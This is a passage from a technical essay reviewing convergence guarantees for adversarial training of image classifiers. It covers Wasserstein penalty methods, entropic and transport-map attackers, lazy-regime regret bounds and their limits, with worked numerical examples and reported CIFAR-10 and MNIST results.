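| Penalty $\gamma$ | Bound on the attacker's move | Inner error remaining per step | Steps to cut it tenfold | $L_\phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 33% | 3 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 50% | 4 | 2.5 |
| 1.1 | 1.82 | 91% | 25 | 22.8 |
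| 1.01 | 1.98 | 99% | 232 | 225.3 |

The attacker gains little reach between $\gamma=1.1$ and $\gamma=1.01$, but both the inner ascent and the bound on training get about ten times worse.

At $\gamma=1$ the attacker's objective is still concave and the best response is unique, but the best response no longer moves at a bounded rate as the weight changes. In one dimension with $w=2$ and $x_0=1$, the best response is 0, which is on the decision boundary. Lowering $w$ to 1.999 moves it to about 0.11, a shift roughly a hundred times the change in $w$.

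When $\gamma$ is below 1, the attacker's best input can jump. With $\gamma=0.5$, $w=2$ and $x_0=2$, the attacker does equally well by moving the input slightly, to 1.915, or across the boundary, to $-1.915$. The weight gradients at these two points are about $-0.04$ and $1.87$, so the surrogate has a kink at $w=2$.

Ascent also starts to fail as an attack. For $x_0=1.9$, ascent from the clean example stops near 1.79, where the attacker's objective is 0.024. The best response is near $-2.03$, where the objective is 0.216.

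### What happened on MNIST

Sinha and colleagues tested WRM on MNIST with a small convolutional network of ELU units, which replace the flat half of a ReLU with an exponential curve so that the slope changes continuously. The transport cost was squared Euclidean distance, with $\gamma\approx0.37$. For comparison, they trained the same network on one-step attacks, iterated versions of these, and PGD, all with the radius WRM had reached.

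Every method classified at least 99% of the clean test images correctly. Under PGD attacks in both the $\ell_2$ and the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the WRM network made the fewest errors at these small radii. WRM training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about as long as the other adversarial methods.

The attacker's objective was strongly concave at 98% of the training points. Squared distance has curvature 2, so at those points the curvature of the loss in the input was below $2\gamma$, or about 0.74. This is encouraging, but it does not establish the hypothesis of Theorem 2, which must hold for every input and every setting of the weights. A check on the trained network also does not measure the curvature earlier in training.

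When $\gamma$ was halved, strong concavity failed at more than 10% of the points, and the differences between the methods narrowed. Sinha and colleagues also compared WRM with methods trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks. At large training budgets, WRM did better than these methods under imperceptible attacks and worse under large ones, especially large $\ell_\infty$ attacks. This may be partly because WRM was trained against Euclidean perturbations, but that can't be the whole explanation, since a heuristic version with an $\ell_\infty$ cost followed a similar pattern.

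### Where the guarantee stops

A WRM user learns the radius only after training, and the radius for a given $\gamma$ varies with the architecture. For CIFAR-10, Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, matched $\gamma=1.5$ to an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.92 for a ResNet-18 and 0.57 for a VGG-16.

The condition $\gamma>L_{zz}$ is hard to verify for a deep network. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a network's Lipschitz constant is NP-hard to compute, and that loose upper bounds reach about $10^6$ for AlexNet, an early large image classifier. Bounding the curvature is generally no easier. The paper argues that a penalty large enough to guarantee strong concavity keeps the attack so close to the training data that the robust objective is almost the ordinary loss.

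How tightly this condition restricts the attacker depends on the slope of the loss as well as its curvature. If the input gradient never exceeds $G$, the attacker moves each input by at most $G/\gamma$, so the condition limits that distance to $G/L_{zz}$. In the logistic example the limit is 2, which is large for inputs of length 1. The MNIST check also suggests that curvature near real data can be modest. But a proof has to use a curvature bound that holds everywhere, and for large networks the known bounds are so large that the attacker can barely move the inputs.

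The constants must also hold for all weights, and Theorem 2 does not limit the weights. The curvature of the logistic loss reaches $\|w\|^2/4$, which is unbounded if $\|w\|$ is, so even logistic regression needs the norm limit to satisfy the assumptions.

ReLU networks violate the smoothness conditions for convergence at any penalty weight $\gamma$. Suppose the loss is $\max(0,x)$ and the cost is $\tfrac12(x-x_0)^2$. For every $x_0$ between $-1/\gamma$ and 0, the attacker's objective has two local maxima, at $x_0$ and $x_0+1/\gamma$. The second is higher when $x_0>-1/(2\gamma)$, but gradient ascent starting at $x_0$ stays there because the slope is zero. A larger $\gamma$ narrows the affected interval but never eliminates it. On synthetic data in the plane, with two classes separated by a ring-shaped gap, Sinha and colleagues found that WRM learned a symmetric boundary with ELU units and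 a lopsided one with ReLU units.

Building on work by Katz and colleagues, Sinha and colleagues prove NP-hardness by reducing 3-SAT, a standard hard logic problem, to the question of whether any perturbation inside a box raises the loss of a ReLU network to a given level. An $\ell_\infty$ limit confines perturbations to a box, so the result applies directly to the pointwise attack. They also cite it for the penalised attack, which the proof does not cover. The proof also shows only that the problem is hard for some weights, which leaves open how hard it is for weights that training produces.

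Finally, the penalty does not rule out useless stationary points. For example, take a network with output $a\tanh(bx)$ and logistic loss. At $a=b=0$ the output is zero for every input, so the attacker gains nothing by moving the input and the gradient in both weights is zero. Training that starts there never changes the weights, so the loss stays at $\log2$ and the network cannot tell the classes apart. This outcome satisfies Theorem 2, so a guarantee of low training loss needs a further assumption, such as convexity in the weights.

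### Smoothing the loss with noise

Yang and colleagues keep the ReLU units and smooth the loss by averaging it over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ added to each input. (This $\sigma$ is unrelated to the gradient variance in Theorem 2.) If the original loss lies between 0 and $M$, the averaged loss has an input gradient with Lipschitz constant at most $2M/\sigma^2$ for any network. The attacker's objective is therefore strongly concave when $\gamma$ exceeds this bound.

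Yang and colleagues then follow the proof of Theorem 2 and claim convergence to a stationary point of the noisy objective at the same $1/\sqrt T$ rate. But they prove only the Lipschitz condition on $L_{zz}$ and assume the other three, and averaging over input noise doesn't obviously remove kinks in the loss as a function of the weights.

A bigger problem is that most of the experiments use $\gamma$ far below the threshold. They set $\sigma=0.1$, which makes the threshold $200M$, or $100M$ with the paper's squared-distance cost, while $\gamma$ ranges from 0.25 to 5. A uniform guess over ten classes already has a cross-entropy of 2.3, so $M$ cannot be small enough to close that gap. A direct calculation improves the constant $2M/\sigma^2$ to about $0.48M/\sigma^2$, but with $M=2.3$ and the squared-distance cost the threshold is still about 56. More noise would lower it but also blur the images.

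Their theory therefore does not cover the training they ran, so its reported success is empirical evidence and does not confirm the theory. On CIFAR-10, at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.92, Yang and colleagues report 66.93% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 50.43% for TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training. I would not rely on these figures to rank the methods.

A network trained on PGD attacks kept only 0.88% accuracy in the same comparison, which suggests that this baseline was poorly tuned. The noise-trained networks also scored higher at a radius of 1.53 (76.19%) than at 0.4 (73.37%). They were trained separately, which could explain the difference, but so could an attack that is less effective against the noise.

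### Averaging over attacks with an entropy term

Sinkhorn robust optimisation deals with the jump in the best response directly. The attacker no longer sends each data point to one place but spreads it over many, and earns a bonus for spreading, equal to $\tau$ times the entropy of the spread. In penalised form, the surrogate becomes

$$\tau\log\int\exp\!\Big(\frac{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma c(z,z_0)}{\tau}\Big)\,dz$$

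and the attacker's best choice is a Gibbs distribution, with density proportional to the exponential inside the integral. As $\tau$ goes to zero, the mass gathers at the highest maximum and the original surrogate returns.

The gradient with respect to the weights is now an average of $\nabla_\theta\ell$ over the Gibbs distribution. If these gradients have norm at most $G_\theta$, differentiating again shows that the surrogate is smooth with constant at most $L_{\theta\theta}+G_\theta^2/\tau$. This bound does not require concavity in the input. Given independent samples from the Gibbs distribution, stochastic gradient descent therefore approaches a stationary point of the entropic objective at the usual $1/\sqrt T$ rate for the squared gradient norm.

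In the logistic example with $\gamma=0.5$ and $x_0=2$, the two best attacks give slopes of $-0.04$ and $1.87$ with respect to the weight. The entropic attacker uses both equally, so for small $\tau$ the slope passes continuously through about 0.92 instead of jumping between these values.

The difficulty is now in the sampling. A valley about 0.33 deep separates the two peaks in that example, and a random walk that starts at one peak takes time that grows like $\exp(0.33/\tau)$ to reach the other. A large $\tau$ makes sampling easy but changes the objective, while a small $\tau$ brings back the original search problem.

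Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested two entropic methods on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5. Sinkhorn robust optimisation reached 49.61% accuracy, and a variant based on the Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao distance reached 50.37%. Plain gradient ascent on the penalised objective, which amounts to WRM without its concavity condition, reached 48.86% in about a fifth of the time, so the entropy term added little accuracy in this experiment.

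### Moving the attacker and the model together

WRM solves the inner problem afresh at every step. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, instead keep a current attack for every data point and improve it by one step each time the weights move. They describe the attack as a transport map $T$, a function that sends each input $x$ to its altered version $T(x)$. In terms of the penalty $\gamma$ (Cheng and colleagues write its inverse), one iteration is

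$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_x\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta,T(x)),\qquad T(x)\leftarrow T(x)+\beta\big[\nabla_z\ell(\theta,T(x))-\gamma(T(x)-x)\big]$$

with both updates computed from the old values. On a finite training set, the map is just a list of altered inputs, or particles, one per example. Each particle keeps its position until its example next comes up in a batch.

In place of strong concavity, Cheng and colleagues assume a Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. Let $h(z)$ be the attacker's objective at one data point and $h^*$ its maximum. The condition requires, for some $\mu>0$ and every $z$,

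$$\tfrac12\|\nabla h(z)\|^2\ge\mu\,(h^*-h(z))$$

The slope can then be zero only at a global maximum. A function can satisfy this without being concave. One example is $-(z^2+3\sin^2z)$. Cheng and colleagues also assume that the maximum is unique and that the loss is jointly smooth in the weights and input, with constant $l_0$.

Under these assumptions, the essential part of Lemma 1 holds again. Let $l=l_0+\gamma$ and $\kappa=l/\mu$. When the weights change, the best map changes by at most $\kappa$ times as much, so the robust objective is smooth. If the attacker's step size is of order $1/l$ and the model's is smaller by a factor of about $\kappa^2$, the method finds weights where the robust objective has gradient norm at most $\delta$ within $O(\kappa^2l/\delta^2)$ iterations. The attack at that point is also nearly stationary.

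WRM needs on the order of $1/\delta^4$ steps to reach the same gradient size. The two counts are not comparable, because each WRM step uses one random example, while the theorem of Cheng and colleagues uses exact averages over the data distribution. They leave the effect of finite samples for later work.

The theory of Cheng and colleagues applies only where the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition holds, though they say it covers every penalty, including those too weak for strong concavity. The condition fails in the logistic example. With $\gamma=0.5$ and $w=2$, the attacker's objective has two peaks for every input between about 1.47 and 2.53. The slope is zero at the lower peak and in the valley between them, which violates the condition.

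The analysis also covers the game with the order reversed, where the attacker commits to a map and the weights are then chosen in response. This time the loss, averaged over the attacked data, must be strongly convex in the weights at every map the algorithm visits. The number of iterations again scales as $1/\delta^2$, and the limit is a stationary point of the attacker's problem. The two versions of the game share stationary points but generally have different solutions.

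A further version drops convexity in the weights as well. It replaces the attacker's gradient step with a proximal step, which maximises the objective minus a penalty for moving far from the current map. The proof needs the interaction between weights and attack to supply the missing curvature, again at every map visited. The count of order $1/\delta^2$ refers to proximal steps, each of which requires solving an optimisation problem. Nobody can check these conditions before training, so they are more useful for explaining why a run succeeded than for predicting whether one will.

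In a regression with 200 points in the plane and $\gamma=2$, the joint method took 751 iterations to bring both gradients below $10^{-5}$. A method with a full inner loop took 752 iterations and reached the same point. The joint method needed 751 gradient evaluations for the attack, about 30% fewer than the 1,078 needed by the inner loop. The difference was no larger because the inner loop started from its previous answer and soon needed only about one evaluation per iteration.

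Gradients also shrank steadily on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the attack moved images in the compressed space of an autoencoder (a network that encodes images as short vectors). These runs used equal step sizes for the model and the attacker. Cheng and colleagues suggest that making one learn faster than the other may be needed only for the proof.

### Training against an imperfect attacker

If the loss is convex in the weights, training can do without smoothness altogether. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues assume weight gradients of length at most $G_\theta$ and let the attacker be suboptimal by an amount $e_t$ at step $t$. After $H$ steps of projected gradient descent, the average of the weights, $\bar\theta$, satisfies

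$$F(\bar\theta)-F(\theta^*)\le\frac{G_\theta\|\theta^0-\theta^*\|}{\sqrt H}+\frac1H\sum_t e_t$$

where $\theta^*$ minimises the robust objective. This is convergence of the objective to its global minimum, up to the attacker's average error, and it holds for any penalty.

This holds because any fixed attack gives a convex function of the weights that never exceeds $F$. The tangent to that function at the current weights therefore lies below $F$ everywhere, and at the current weights it falls short of $F$ by $e_t$. Gradient descent on a convex function still works when the tangents are slightly too low. The attack can therefore be far from the best one in the input space, as long as its value is close.

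For a weak penalty, $e_t$ may not be small. In the logistic example at $x_0=1.9$, ascent from the clean input falls short by 0.19, and further training would not reduce this gap. Deep networks are not convex in their weights either. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues expect similar behaviour near a local minimum but do not prove it.

They do offer a way to find better attacks. In an optimal attack, exchanging destinations among data points cannot reduce the total squared distance, a property known as cyclical monotonicity. Running ascent separately from each point can violate this property. In their example with two bumps in the loss, a particle starting at $(-1,1)$ ends at $(2.17,1.98)$, and one starting at $(1,-1)$ ends at $(-3.96,-2.00)$. The squared distances sum to 36.6. Swapping the destinations lowers the sum to 28.0 without changing the total loss, so 8.6 units of the original squared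 distance were unnecessary.

The first remedy, multi-start particle ascent, shares destinations within a batch. Each data point takes whichever current destination gives it the highest objective, then all particles take some ascent steps, and the cycle repeats. If every ascent continues to a stationary point, the process stops after finitely many rounds. For every positive penalty, the probability that the attack is nearly optimal approaches 1 as the batch grows. This theorem assumes that the data have positive density everywhere, which is not true of images with a bounded pixel range. In thousands of dimensions, the batch may also have to be very large.

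Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' second remedy builds cyclical monotonicity into the attacker. By a theorem of Rockafellar, a map has this property exactly when it is the gradient of a convex function (or a subgradient, where the function has kinks). By Brenier's theorem, which gives the paper its title, optimal transport from a distribution with a density takes this form. They therefore train a network that is convex in its input and use its gradient as the attack. They take several training steps on this network for each step on the classifier.

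On CIFAR-10 they report the following accuracies at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5:

| Training method | Clean | AutoAttack | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise PGD | 90.05% | 50.26% | 659 |
| Separate particle ascent | 90.08% | 48.86% | 1,320 |
| Multi-start particle ascent | 91.39% | 54.47% | 3,612 |
| Gradient of a convex network | 91.41% | 57.71% | 4,037 |

The gains over separate ascent are large, but wasted movement doesn't explain all the differences between methods. The Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao variant wasted about seven times as much squared distance as separate ascent but was still slightly more robust. Removing the waste is necessary but not sufficient for an optimal attack, because a cyclically monotone map, such as the identity, can still miss the highest peaks of the loss. No theorem bounds $e_t$ for the convex network, so only experiments support its results on CIFAR-10.

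## Convergence against a fixed perturbation ball

A fixed ball, unlike a penalty on distance, adds no curvature to the attacker's problem. The worst input can therefore jump across the ball after a tiny change in the weights, and the smoothness argument behind WRM fails. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, avoid this problem with a proof that uses nothing about the attacked inputs except that they stay inside the ball. The convexity the proof needs comes from the model, which is so wide that its output is almost linear in the weights.

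### An attacker who picks the loss

In online learning, a learner plays a repeated game against an opponent. In each round the learner commits to weights $\theta_t$, the opponent picks a loss function $\ell_t$, and the learner incurs the loss $\ell_t(\theta_t)$. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed weights over the same rounds.

Adversarial training fits this description. Let $\ell_t(\theta)$ be the average loss of weights $\theta$ on the examples that the attacker altered to fool $\theta_t$. These examples do not change with $\theta$, so $\ell_t$ is an ordinary training loss.

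Suppose for now that every $\ell_t$ is convex and that its gradient $g_t$ at $\theta_t$ has length at most $G$. Take any comparison weights $u$. After a gradient step of size $\alpha$,

$$\|\theta_{t+1}-u\|^2=\|\theta_t-u\|^2-2\alpha\,g_t\cdot(\theta_t-u)+\alpha^2\|g_t\|^2$$

By convexity, $g_t\cdot(\theta_t-u)$ is at least $\ell_t(\theta_t)-\ell_t(u)$. So whenever the current weights do worse than $u$, the step pulls them towards $u$, apart from the small last term. The squared distance to $u$ can't fall below zero, which limits how often and how badly the current weights can lose. Summing over $T$ steps, with $D$ for the starting distance to $u$ and $\alpha=D/(G\sqrt T)$, gives

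$$\frac1T\sum_t\ell_t(\theta_t)\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_t\ell_t(u)+\frac{DG}{\sqrt T}$$

The left side is the average loss under the training attack. Write $L_A(\theta)$ for that loss and $L_*(\theta)$ for the robust loss. On the right, $\ell_t(u)$ is the loss of $u$ on examples built to fool somebody else. Those examples still lie inside the ball, so $\ell_t(u)\le L_*(u)$. Hence

$$\frac1T\sum_t L_A(\theta_t)\;\le\;L_*(u)+\frac{DG}{\sqrt T}$$

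The argument does not require the attack to be optimal, the worst input to be unique, or $L_A$ to be continuous in the weights, and it does not use Danskin's theorem.

The bound limits the average robust loss over training, but the loss can still rise on a single step, as the counterexample to descent shows. In the one-weight model with radius 1.2, a step from the optimum took the weight to $-0.1$ and raised the robust loss. If training continues at that step size, the weight climbs back in eleven small steps and then drops again. Over the whole cycle, the robust loss averages about 0.005 above its minimum, and halving the step size roughly halves the excess.

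The argument also depends little on the attack model. Under a penalised attack, the penalty for moving the inputs doesn't depend on the weights, so each round's loss stays convex and the same derivation works with $\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi_\gamma]$ in place of $L_*$. The attack model does affect how well the best comparison weights perform, since a stronger attacker leaves a higher $L_*(u)$.

### Why width helps

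A network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the argument needs the lazy regime. Take a two-layer network with $m$ hidden units and output $\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_r a_r\sigma(w_r^\top x)$, where each $a_r$ is $\pm1$, inputs have length 1, and $\sigma$ is smooth with second derivative at most $C$. Let the hidden weights move a total distance $R$. The output can change by an amount of order $R$. But the movement is spread over $m$ units, and the part of the change that is not linear in the weights is at most

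$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_r\frac C2\|\Delta w_r\|^2=\frac{CR^2}{2\sqrt m}$$

For fixed $R$, the nonlinear part of the output vanishes as the network's width $m$ grows, while the linear part does not. A convex loss applied to an output that is linear in the weights is convex in the weights, so the regret bound holds up to an error of order $R^2/\sqrt m$. Keeping that error below a tolerance $\nu$ requires a width of order $R^4/\nu^2$, matching the width in the two-layer theorem of Gao and colleagues.

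Ordinary lazy-regime proofs check near-linearity only at the $n$ training inputs, but here the attacker may pick any input in $n$ balls. Gao and colleagues therefore confine both data and attacks to the unit sphere and prove near-linearity on the whole sphere at once. They use the fact that a small change of input has the same effect on the later layers as a small change of the first trained weight matrix, so a bound at one input also holds at nearby inputs. They then cover the sphere with such neighbourhoods, whose number grows exponentially with the input dimension $d$. The chance of failure in each one falls fast enough with width that a width of order $d^2$ is sufficient.

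### Gao et al.'s convergence theorem

Theorem 4.1 of Gao and colleagues covers deep ReLU networks with $H$ trained layers of width $m$. The loss must be convex, smooth and Lipschitz in the network's output. After each step, the trainer projects every layer back to within $R/\sqrt m$ of its starting weights; call the allowed region $B(R)$. If, up to constants,

$$m\ge\max\!\Big(\frac{R^9H^{16}}{\nu^7},\,d^2\Big)\quad\text{and}\quad T\approx\frac{R^2H^2}{\nu^2}$$

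then with high probability

$$\min_{t\le T}L_A(\theta_t)\;\le\;\min_{\theta\in B(R)}L_*(\theta)+\nu$$

At some step, the loss under the training attack comes within $\nu$ of the best robust loss available near initialisation. The guarantee is for the best iterate, which may not be the last.

The steep powers come from the kinks in ReLU. With smooth units the departure from linearity shrank like $m^{-1/2}$, but here it shrinks only like $m^{-1/6}$, so pushing it below $\nu$ requires a width of order $\nu^{-6}$. The seventh power allows for logarithmic factors. Halving $\nu$ multiplies the required width by 128 and the number of steps by 4. Doubling the depth multiplies the width by 65,536, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that extra depth can only worsen their bound. With $R=1$, three layers, $\nu=0.1$ and the unknown constant set to 1, the theorem requires about $4\times10^{14}$ units per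 layer.

In practice, training doesn't project the weights, and Gao and colleagues drop the projection for two-layer networks with smooth units. If the weights stay within $3R$ of the start, the regret bound applies throughout. If they leave that region, they must have moved away from the comparison weights. The distance formula above allows that only if some earlier iterate had a loss within $\nu$ of the target, in which case training had already succeeded.

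These results bound the training-attack loss relative to $\min L_*$ over $B(R)$, which might itself be large. An absolute guarantee requires showing that a robust network exists near the starting weights. Gao and colleagues show this for two-layer networks with squared ReLU units, provided that the balls around differently labelled points don't overlap, even after one is reflected through the origin. The width is then of order $\nu^{-(d+1)}$, up to a logarithmic factor. For a CIFAR-10 image with $d=3{,}072$ and $\nu=0.1$, that is $10^{3073}$. They describe results of this kind as qualitative guidance, which seems right, because the theorem establishes little about the required width beyond its being finite.

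### Replacing dimension by separation

Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, removed the exponential dependence on dimension. They study two-layer ReLU networks in which only the hidden weights train, against an $\ell_2$ attacker of radius $\varepsilon$ on the unit sphere. Their extra assumption is that the training points are well separated. If every two points are at least $\delta$ apart, the separability $s$ can be any positive number with

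$$s\le\delta(\delta-2\varepsilon)$$

For $n$ training points, a width polynomial in $d$ and $(n/\nu)^{1/s}$ is enough for adversarial training to bring the training-attack loss below $\nu$. The number of steps is also polynomial in $(n/\nu)^{1/s}$. The loss bound contains no unknown optimum and requires no projection.

The quantity $s$ comes from an explicit construction of a robust function. For unit vectors, $u^\top v=1-\tfrac12\|u-v\|^2$. An attacked copy of $x_i$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x_i$, so its inner product with $x_i$ is at least $1-\varepsilon^2/2$. An attacked copy of any other point is at least $\delta-\varepsilon$ away, so its inner product with $x_i$ is at most $1-(\delta-\varepsilon)^2/2$. The gap between the two values is

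$$\tfrac12\big[(\delta-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2\big]=\tfrac12\delta(\delta-2\varepsilon)$$

A function $q$ that rises from 0 to 1 inside this gap distinguishes attacked copies of $x_i$ from other inputs, so the sum $\sum_i y_i\,q(x_i^\top x)$ is close to the correct label throughout every ball. Zhang and colleagues take $q$ to be a polynomial, because a wide network near its starting weights can approximate a polynomial of low degree with small coefficients. A narrower gap requires a higher degree, and they use a degree of at most $\frac{24}{s}\ln(48n/\nu)$. The coefficients can grow exponentially with the degree, and therefore as a power of $n/\nu$ with exponent proportional to $1/s$.

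With $\delta=1$, 50,000 training points and $\nu=0.1$, the numbers are:

| Attack radius | $s$ | $1/s$ | Degree bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 453 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 680 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 | 2,039 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 50 | 20,392 |

The true exponent is $1/s$ times a large constant. Carrying the coefficient bound through the proof gives a factor of $2^{12 \times \text{degree}}$, which is more than $10^{1600}$ for the first row. The width is therefore "polynomial" in dimension and sample size only at fixed $s$, and it is far too large for any network that could be built.

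To support the separation assumption, Zhang and colleagues note that random points on their slice of the sphere are about 1.2 apart in high dimension, while attack radii in practice are usually at most 1/20. They also measured nearest-neighbour distances for 500 CIFAR-10 training images and found few very small ones. Images that are too close together can be left out of the data and counted as errors. The theorem also has implications for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, through the conversion between norms. If the pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image have a root mean square of 0.5, scaling the image to length 1 turns an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 into a Euclidean radius of about 0.06.

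The condition is stricter than necessary because it applies to every pair of points, including pairs with the same label. Two nearly identical photographs of one cat therefore spoil the bound, even though no classifier would struggle with them. Zhang and colleagues also concede that the width stays exponential in $1/s$ even as the attack radius goes to zero, whereas ordinary training needs only polynomial width.

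### The bound covers the attack used in training

All these inequalities bound $L_A$, the loss under whatever attack the trainer used. If that attack leaves every image unchanged, the theorems still apply, but they guarantee only a small loss on clean images, which does not imply robustness.

The convex bound of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues shows what the regret bound omits. Their bound on the robust loss has an extra term, the average of the attacker's errors $e_t$. Since $L_A(\theta_t)=L_*(\theta_t)-e_t$, moving that term to the other side gives the regret bound. The regret proof does not need a good attacker because it does not bound the loss under one.

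Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee gets stronger as the training attack does, and they list robustness to a larger family of attacks as an open problem. They also note that their analysis extends to certified training, in which the trainer minimises a computable upper bound on the robust loss. A small bound would imply real robustness, but the result would only be as good as the best certified loss near initialisation.

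In single-step training, the gap between $L_A$ and $L_*$ can reach its maximum. During catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under a multi-step attack collapses, often within a short period of training, while accuracy under the single-step attack stays high. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on one-step attacks ended up in this state. A regret bound for single-step training would still hold throughout the collapse.

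A one-dimensional example shows how the network can get away with it. Suppose the clean input is 0, the radius is 1, and the network's margin in favour of the right label is

$$g(x)=4-6\sin(\pi x)$$

with logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-g})$. At the clean input the margin is 4 and the loss is 0.018. The loss rises to the right, so FGSM takes one step of length 1 and lands on $x=1$. The margin there is 4 again. The network looks perfectly robust under the training attack, but at $x=0.5$ the margin is $-2$ and the loss is 2.13. PGD with steps of 0.25 gets there in two steps. The network has bent its loss between the clean input and the one place where the attacker looks.

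### Measuring how good an attack is

One partial reply is to monitor the attacks during training. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a first-order stationarity criterion for this. For an attacked input $\hat x$ in the $\ell_\infty$ ball around $x_0$, it is

$$c(\hat x)=\max_{\|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\nabla\ell(\hat x)\cdot(x-\hat x)=\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell(\hat x)\|_1-\nabla\ell(\hat x)\cdot(\hat x-x_0)$$

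This is the largest further gain that the slope at $\hat x$ predicts anywhere in the ball. It is zero when the gradient vanishes, or when every pixel is already at the edge of the ball in the direction of the gradient. In the example above, the criterion is 0.68 at the FGSM input and zero at $x=0.5$, so it correctly identifies the FGSM input as the bad attack.

*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) relates the criterion to the shape of the loss. In one dimension, if the PGD steps all point the same way and together exceed the radius, they end at the edge of the ball with a criterion of zero. A positive value therefore means that the steps did not all point the same way, which suggests a rugged loss.

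A low value is weaker evidence than a high one. In the same example, the criterion is also zero at $x=-0.5$, where the loss is lowest. The criterion can also be low after a failed attack if the model is confident. Multiplying the margin by 5 lowers the criterion at the FGSM input to about $4\times10^{-7}$ because the loss becomes flat there, even though the loss at $x=0.5$ is then 10.

If the loss were concave over the ball, these failures could not occur. A concave function lies below its tangents, so the attacker's shortfall $e_t$ would be at most $c(\hat x)$. The convergence theorem of Wang and colleagues assumes strong concavity with some constant $\mu$ for every setting of the weights. It then gives the WRM rate, with $\mu$ in place of $\gamma-L_{zz}$ and the criterion in place of the inner error. They justify the assumption by appeal to distributionally robust optimisation, but there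 the curvature comes from the penalty, and a fixed ball has no penalty. For logistic regression, the loss is convex in the input. For a ReLU network with cross-entropy, it is convex on each region where the network is linear, so it can't be strongly concave over any ball, and the theorem does not cover the usual networks.

The experiments are more useful. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-layer network on CIFAR-10 and sorted PGD attacks on test images into 20 groups by their criterion. Loss rose and accuracy fell almost linearly as the criterion decreased. When they varied the step size of the training attack, the final robustness varied with the distribution of the criterion, but the loss distributions looked almost the same in every run.

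They also found that weak attacks do no harm early in training. Using FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs and PGD afterwards gave a more robust network than using PGD throughout. They turned this into a schedule that stops each attack once its criterion falls below a threshold, and lowers the threshold to zero over training. With radius 8/255, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 40.0% to 42.4% on the small network. On a wide network it rose from 45.8% to 48.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.3% to 85.0%. These gains are modest and were measured with attacks much like the training attack. The regret bound averages over all steps and does not explain why early and late attacks should matter differently.

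### Robustness inside the lazy regime

Another objection is that training in this regime, where the weights barely move, may not be able to produce a robust network. *Adversarial Robustness Is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Ullah and colleagues, 2022) showed that two-layer networks trained this way remain vulnerable to a single step of gradient ascent, even when they generalise well on clean data.

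This doesn't contradict the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, because the two results use "near initialisation" with different constants. The 2022 result concerns hidden units that each move a distance of order $1/\sqrt m$, with a modest constant. The robust network that Zhang and colleagues construct needs a constant $R$ that is a power of $n/\nu$ with exponent proportional to $1/s$. Each unit still moves very little, but only because the width is enormous. At any realistic width, weights that moved as far as this construction requires would have left the lazy regime. So the convergence theorems probably explain little about how trained networks become robust, even where their conclusion (a low robust training loss) matches what people see.

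Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, analysed a network that does learn features. Their data contain robust features, which are sparse, and non-robust features, which are dense but easy to perturb. They proved that ordinary training of a two-layer convolutional network mainly learns the non-robust features, and that gradient-based adversarial training strengthens the robust ones. Their analysis uses an actual gradient step as the attack rather than an oracle, but the proof relies on a very specific model of the data.

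### From training loss to test error

A low robust training loss does not guarantee a low robust test loss. *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (Li and Telgarsky, 2023) proves that training a two-layer ReLU network with the logistic loss in the lazy regime can bring the robust test loss arbitrarily close to the lowest that any measurable function achieves. The result allows noisy labels and very general perturbation sets, and it does not assume that data points are separated.

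The proof again uses comparison weights, this time because the best robust loss may be well above zero when labels are noisy or balls overlap across classes. Driving the training loss to zero would then be the wrong goal. Li and Telgarsky bound the trained network's test loss by its training loss, compare that with the training loss of a fixed reference network, and then compare that with the reference network's test loss. The first and last steps need a bound on the gap between training and test loss. This bound grows with the distance the weights have moved, so Li and Telgarsky stop training once that distance reaches a set limit.

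The result has two limitations. It assumes an oracle that finds the worst input at every step, which sets $e_t$ to zero and so leaves the main objection unanswered. It also controls the logistic loss, which can be nearly optimal when the error rate is not. Li and Telgarsky give an example with inputs $+1$ and $-1$, labelled by their sign, and an attacker who can turn each into the other. The lowest possible robust error is 50%, which a classifier achieves by always giving the same answer. A model that outputs 0.01 at $+1$ and $-0.01$ at $-1$ has a robust logistic loss of 0.698, close to the optimum of 0.693, yet the attacker can make it wrong every time. Moving the decision threshold slightly away from zero brings the error back to 50%, and they prove that a suitable threshold always fixes the problem.

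Li and Telgarsky rely on early stopping, so their analysis doesn't cover networks that fit noisy labels exactly. Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024) study that case in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. Overfitting is benign when a model fits its noisy training data completely and still predicts well. They prove that, under an assumption on the data distribution and a moderate $\ell_2$ budget, adversarial training of two-layer networks reaches near-zero robust training loss and near-optimal robust test error. So fitting the attacked training data needn't ruin robustness, though large networks trained on images often behave worse.

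### Fixed balls and penalties compared

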